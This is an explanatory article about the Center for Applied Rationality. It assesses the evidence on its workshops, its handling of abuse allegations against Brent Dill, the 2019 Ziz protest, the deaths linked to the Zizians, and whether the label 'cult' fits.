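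Ben Kuhn, who helped run a philanthropy group at Harvard, wondered in 2013 why the testimonials were so glowing. Before attending, he gave a 50 percent chance that the workshop makes people feel they are improving but has no real effect, 20 percent that it attracts LessWrong readers who are disposed to like it, 10 percent that people who have paid so much feel obliged to make an effort afterwards, and 20 percent that it teaches things that work. A month after his workshop, which he attended with substantial financial aid, he put the last explanation at 85 percent and each of the others at 5 percent.

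Kuhn had gone from thinking a merely pleasant workshop two and a half times as likely as an effective one to thinking the effective one 17 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, that change is justified only if what he experienced was more than 40 times as probable at an effective workshop as at a merely pleasant one. His enthusiasm can't justify it, because a workshop that only makes people feel better would produce enthusiasm too. Faster replies to email and a shorter to-do list are better evidence, but he admitted that he had kept little hard data, and a month is not long. A few months later, CFAR's fundraising appeal quoted Kuhn among its satisfied alumni.

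The ratings still make it unlikely that many participants felt cheated, and Beswick had kept up her swimming for longer than in her earlier attempts.

### What the journalists checked

Matsakis could vouch for Beswick to some extent, but she took the trial results from CFAR. She openly attributed the claim of lasting benefits to data CFAR had "internally collected", but she did not report that the sample was too small to detect much or that most outcomes had not improved. CFAR had been more cautious in its own fundraising appeal, telling donors that "the jury is still out" on whether the workshops were useful to participants.

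Kahn's only evidence was her own improved habits. At The Wall Street Journal, Angela Chen had at least consulted an outsider, Daniel Kahneman. Kill Screen's *Teach yourself to think more like a computer* is a short follow-up that credits Motherboard. It repeats CFAR's description of its methods and prices but doesn't mention the trial.

No independent researchers seem to have tested the workshops by the end of 2026. Keys wrote that CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, before the workshop and a year later, and had almost finished collecting their answers. Those results would have shown whether anyone besides the participants noticed a difference, but CFAR does not seem to have published them.

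## Reporting on abuse, protest and violence around CFAR, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 several people accused Brent Dill, who had volunteered and worked for CFAR, of abusing his partners. Bloomberg Businessweek brought the case to a much wider readership in 2023. Masked protesters demonstrated at a CFAR event in 2019, and from 2022 people from the same small group became suspects in a series of violent deaths. By its own account, CFAR made serious mistakes over Dill. Its connection to the deaths is much weaker, but reporters and critics have used the word "cult" in writing about both the Dill case and the deaths.

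### The accusations against Brent Dill

Dill began commenting on LessWrong in 2012 and moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley two years later. Between 2015 and 2017 he attended two CFAR workshops and helped at three other CFAR events as a volunteer or contractor. He told several staff members that he hoped to take "control of CFAR" one day, which they understood as an unwanted offer of help.

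In January 2018 one of Dill's former partners complained to the Alumni Community Disputes Council. CFAR had set up this panel of three volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to hear disputes and advise on who should be allowed at its events. In April the panel advised against banning Dill, and CFAR's leaders agreed. For privacy reasons, the panel did not tell them in its report that the complaint was about abuse. The report repeated Dill's usual stories about himself almost word for word, and CFAR later wrote that it "largely read like a pro-Brent press release".

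Three Medium posts made the accusations public that September. Ellen Huet described them in *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*, her March 2023 feature for Bloomberg Businessweek. Two of Dill's former partners, both 19 during the relationships and about half his age, said that he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sadomasochistic scenarios. Dill did not respond to Huet's requests for comment.

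The panel responded to the posts by emailing people in the community about its earlier investigation. According to Huet, the panel called Dill "an important community hub and driver" in its summary and recommended seeing him as an ally. In the email, the panel also named the person who had complained in confidence and claimed that the posts contained nothing new. In fact, it had known most of what was in the first post, but not what was in the other two.

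Two days later CFAR apologised, dissolved the panel and banned Dill until a better process could review the case. It described the ban as a precaution and "not a statement of judgment". But in a long account the following spring, CFAR wrote that it considered the allegations credible and believed Dill had "physically, sexually, and emotionally abused at least two of his partners".

Huet combines these steps in one sentence, in which CFAR apologises for its "terribly inadequate" response, disbands the committee and bans Dill. The quoted phrase comes from the later account and refers to how CFAR's leaders had handled the panel's report. Keeping the steps separate matters because CFAR took about six months to say this. It spent some of that time investigating, which one of the staff members involved later estimated took hundreds of hours. But CFAR must have known from the start that Dill had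 worked at its events and had friends on its staff, and it mentioned neither in its first apology.

The later account describes Dill's conduct at a 2017 summer programme for high school students that CFAR helped to run. Many of the staff already found him manipulative and dismissive of ordinary ethics, but they let him assist. He invited one student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert, after persuading a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in, but the student had already decided not to go. The student later reported no harm. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but didn't ban him from its other events. The employee who had asked for permission left in November 2018.

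CFAR wrote this account of itself, so readers have reason to be cautious about its claim that most of the staff knew nothing of the abuse before the posts appeared. Other parts are more convincing because they reflect badly on CFAR. Staff had kept Dill away from a number of events, but they decided each case separately and didn't consider the overall pattern. None of them had searched online for his old writings, which might have shown them that several earlier communities had thrown him out. He also attended at least two workshop afterparties after his former partner had gone to the panel.

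CFAR knew of no serious harm that had come directly from its dealings with Dill. But many people said they had met him at a CFAR event or trusted him more because they saw him there, so CFAR conceded that its mistakes might well have led to harm.

The case also cost CFAR money. According to Timelines Wiki, CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018 because of the controversy, and in April 2019 the Long Term Future Fund, which pays for work on large-scale risks, granted it $150,000 to help cover the gap. Dill still has defenders. In *Brent Dill*, the pseudonymous Defender (2026) writes that Dill did nothing wrong, withdraws the claim in the next line, and says that those who know the full story won't tell it publicly, so readers can't check the defence.

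### Bloomberg's wider claims

Huet's article is mostly about the overlapping circles of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers in the Bay Area, and only a small part is about Dill. Huet interviewed eight women, who described sexual harassment and abuse as distressingly common there. Five of them said men in the community had assaulted them or committed other sexual misconduct. Women who complained to the police or to community mediators told her that people had branded them troublemakers. One said she had lost job offers and speaking invitations after confronting a prominent AI researcher.

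These are serious claims, but most are not about CFAR. Eight interviews also can't show whether abuse is more common among rationalists than elsewhere, since Huet was looking for people with something to report. One person who replied to the article online argued that the shortage of women would raise their risk even if the men were no worse than average. Sam Frank counted about three men for every woman at his CFAR workshop. If one man in a hundred harasses women, a group with equal numbers of men and women would have one harasser for every hundred women, while a group with the ratio Frank counted would have about three.

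That point about rates is reasonable, though it offers the women little comfort. It also doesn't explain why people who reported abuse faced hostility, which is the more specific complaint in Huet's article. The Dill case supports her on this, because CFAR's panel exposed a complainant's name while praising the man complained about.

Huet also describes the experience of Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher at MIRI whose work sometimes involved imagining the worst suffering an AI could inflict. In 2017 she spent three weeks in hospital with delusions that she was "intrinsically evil" and had destroyed parts of the world. She had taken psychedelics, but she also blamed her job, where nightmare scenarios and ordinary life had become hard to separate. Her account is good evidence of how working there felt to her, but it doesn't establish what caused the breakdown. She was working for MIRI at the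 time, not attending a CFAR workshop.

CFAR appears in this part of the article mainly through its social life. Huet writes that some rationalists gathered around employees of MIRI and CFAR, lived together and "debugged" one another at parties, questioning each other aggressively in the hope of producing more rational thoughts. At CFAR workshops, a bug was a problem such as never getting round to exercise, but at a party, with no instructor or closing session, people could use the same idea to justify harshly criticizing a friend.

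### The 2019 protest

In November 2019 Jack LaSota, a blogger who goes by Ziz, and three others blocked the way to a retreat centre in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, where CFAR was holding an alumni reunion. They wore masks and robes. In their flyers, they accused MIRI and CFAR of covering up sexual misconduct, among other things. The police arrested all four.

LaSota had attended CFAR workshops before turning against the organisation. Evan Ratliff's 2025 Wired feature on the group describes her move from the rationalist community to that break. The Dill case somewhat supports a charge that CFAR had handled abuse badly, but it fits less well with a charge of concealment, since CFAR had published its long account of the case only months before the protest.

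Authorities allege that LaSota faked her own death to escape the charges from the protest. She disappeared again after police in Pennsylvania accused her of obstructing a murder investigation, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026).

### Six deaths

Outsiders call the people around LaSota "Zizians". Reporters describe them as young, very intelligent computer scientists with radical views on veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. The group became national news in January 2025, when a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout on a Vermont highway.

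News outlets use different terms for the deaths linked to the Zizians. WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025) refers to six killings in three states, VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) to "six homicides", and CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026) to six deaths. All three totals match the same six people, two of whom belonged to the group.

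| Who died | When and where | In the group? | Criminal case, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | 2022, California, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind | Yes | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham face charges over the attack; courts have postponed their trial several times |
| Richard and Rita Zajko | December 31, 2022, Pennsylvania | No | Prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with murder in June 2026 |
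| Curtis Lind | January 2025, California | No | Maximilian Snyder faces a charge of killing him |
| David Maland, Border Patrol agent | January 20, 2025, Vermont | No | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty; the court has set no trial date |
| Felix Bauckholt | January 20, 2025, Vermont, in the same shootout | Yes | Another border agent fired the fatal shots |

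"Six homicides" is defensible because "homicide" can mean any killing of one person by another, including by a border agent. But a reader who sees "six killings" next to a group's name will probably assume that the group killed six people. Four of the dead were outsiders, and by June 2026 nobody had stood trial for any of their deaths.

The Pennsylvania charges are the most recent. Michelle Zajko has denied killing her parents, and in a court filing she suggested her father might have shot her mother and then himself. The prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, said she was in the house and arranged the deaths, but may not have fired the gun herself. He said his office had no "smoking gun" and did not know who her accomplices were. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car arriving shortly before midnight and then a high voice shouting what sounded like "Mom".

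No one has charged LaSota with any of the killings. She, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, face gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland, where police arrested them in February 2025. A federal grand jury also indicted LaSota for possessing guns, including a .50 calibre rifle, while a fugitive (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition as a Fugitive*). In March 2026 her lawyer told the court that she might not be mentally fit to stand trial, and the judge ordered an evaluation. Her cases were still on hold for it in June. Blank left jail on $15,000 bail with a GPS tracker (Star Tribune, 2026), so the figure of seven jailed members in some stories is out of date.

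The word "cult" had practical consequences in Maryland. A landowner who found LaSota, Zajko and Blank living in box trucks gave them until morning to leave, then changed his mind and called the police. The trooper who came testified that a dispatcher had told him about a news story on the group, which the Associated Press had published a day earlier. He said the coverage was one reason he wanted to identify the three before they left. His report on the arrests calls them the "Zizians Cult".

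Court reporting barely mentions CFAR. WHYY refers to "a 2019 protest in California" without saying whose event was being protested. VTDigger describes LaSota's group as an offshoot of the rationalist movement, which is fair. LaSota attended CFAR's workshops and later turned against the organization, and none of the charges concerns anything that happened at the workshops.

### What a cult would look like

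Jennifer Kahn called the atmosphere of her 2015 workshop "cultish" after four days in a crowded house, but the later critics had more serious concerns. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist, told Huet that people will do "all sorts of crazy stuff" if you convince them it will help prevent the end of the world. Yuan left a mathematics PhD, gave up on saving for retirement and drifted away from old friends after coming to believe that AI might wipe out humanity within 20 years.

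The journalist Max Read wrote about the Zizians in his newsletter in January 2025. He said people need to be able to reject an argument because it sounds nuts, even when they can't refute it point by point. He thought rationalists train themselves out of doing this, and that this makes them easier to recruit into cults.

The most detailed reply comes from Ozy Brennan, a self-described rationalist. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups on the edges of the rationalist community. They included some of Brennan's former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Such ties might make a writer gentler, but they also helped Brennan reach people who rarely talk to journalists.

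Brennan agrees with much of what Read says. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything that follows from a belief, and they admire people who break ordinary rules to reach their goals. Someone who does both with a false belief can do great damage. In Brennan's view, the Zizians did this with decision theory, the study of how to make choices. They held that one should always escalate when threatened. Such a policy can deter threats, because nobody gains by threatening a person who never gives in, but only if the other side knows about the policy and believes it. A border agent at a traffic stop doesn't know about it, so it can't deter him and can only make the encounter more dangerous.

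Brennan is sure that this belief caused the violence, and points out that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, which makes mind control unlikely. The evidence does not justify Brennan's certainty about the cause. Brennan admits that the group has no former members to interview and that any account of life inside it is speculative. Rouse, who had investigated for years, said it was hard to name a motive for the deaths of Zajko's parents.

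The article is stronger when it compares groups. Brennan asked people what they had done all day. Members of Benton House, an early rationalist group house that turned out well, had learned to drive, played games and found programming jobs. People in or close to the troubled groups remembered conversations of up to ten hours about each other's motives, including what it meant to eat the last chip. The pattern was the same inside Geoff Anders's organisation, Leverage Research, where teams with practical projects, such as developing a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal. Teams that spent their days "debugging" one another did much worse, and some members came to believe in demons.

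Another example is Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Dill, who taught its members that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. When a follower objected to something he had done, he would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. This makes it easier to see how CFAR's staff, some of whom were his friends, could have come to doubt their own reactions to him.

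Brennan finds that CFAR's problems never came close to Leverage's, although by this reasoning CFAR should have been in trouble, since its whole subject is how people think and what they want. Brennan grants that CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between developing a curriculum, managing staff and giving therapy. But it mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, held no eight-hour debugging sessions, and dropped techniques that didn't seem to leave participants happier and better off.

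The first two reasons are stronger than the third. Time limits and a steady supply of strangers make it hard for a group to lose touch with the outside world. Participants being happier is less convincing, because people can leave an intense group feeling wonderful, as some members of Black Lotus did. CFAR isn't among the three groups that Brennan says interviewees came from, so this passage may rest on weaker evidence than the rest.

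Some writers prefer "high-demand group" to "cult" for a group that asks for unusual commitment and controls much of its members' lives. Leverage came close to this, because its researchers lived, worked and dated together, and it handled their meals, transport and even their mail. CFAR participants had a heavy schedule of nine hours of classes a day, but they paid for only a few days and then went home, so they didn't depend on the organisation for a place to live.

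The question is harder to answer for the staff and the friends who lived around them. In an online argument that followed Taylor's account of her breakdown, one commenter conceded that CFAR managers had sometimes debugged the people who worked for them, but said Leverage had done this at least ten times as much. A CFAR staff member said that CFAR had no agreements forbidding employees to criticise it, and that they criticised it more often than they praised it. Both were defending CFAR, but CFAR also published several pages about its own failures, which an organisation that silences its members would not normally do.

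The disputes panel is more awkward evidence. Most organisations that sell short courses don't need a council to hear complaints about their former students' relationships. CFAR set one up because it had become a centre of its alumni's social lives, but it gave the job to three volunteers without making sure they knew how to investigate abuse. Dill wanted CFAR's approval because it carried weight with the alumni. CFAR had a great deal of influence over a community and took too little care with it, which is a different failing from the excessive control over members that "cult" suggests.

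CFAR reached a similar conclusion in 2019, writing that it had spent plenty of time improving its workshops but very little vetting its volunteers and guests, and that it had undervalued procedures that still work when someone is manipulating the people in charge. It adopted rules that made it easier for staff to object to an invitation. When it returned in 2025 as "a" Center for Applied Rationality, it explained that it did not want to look like it was trying to be the one canonical place for such work.
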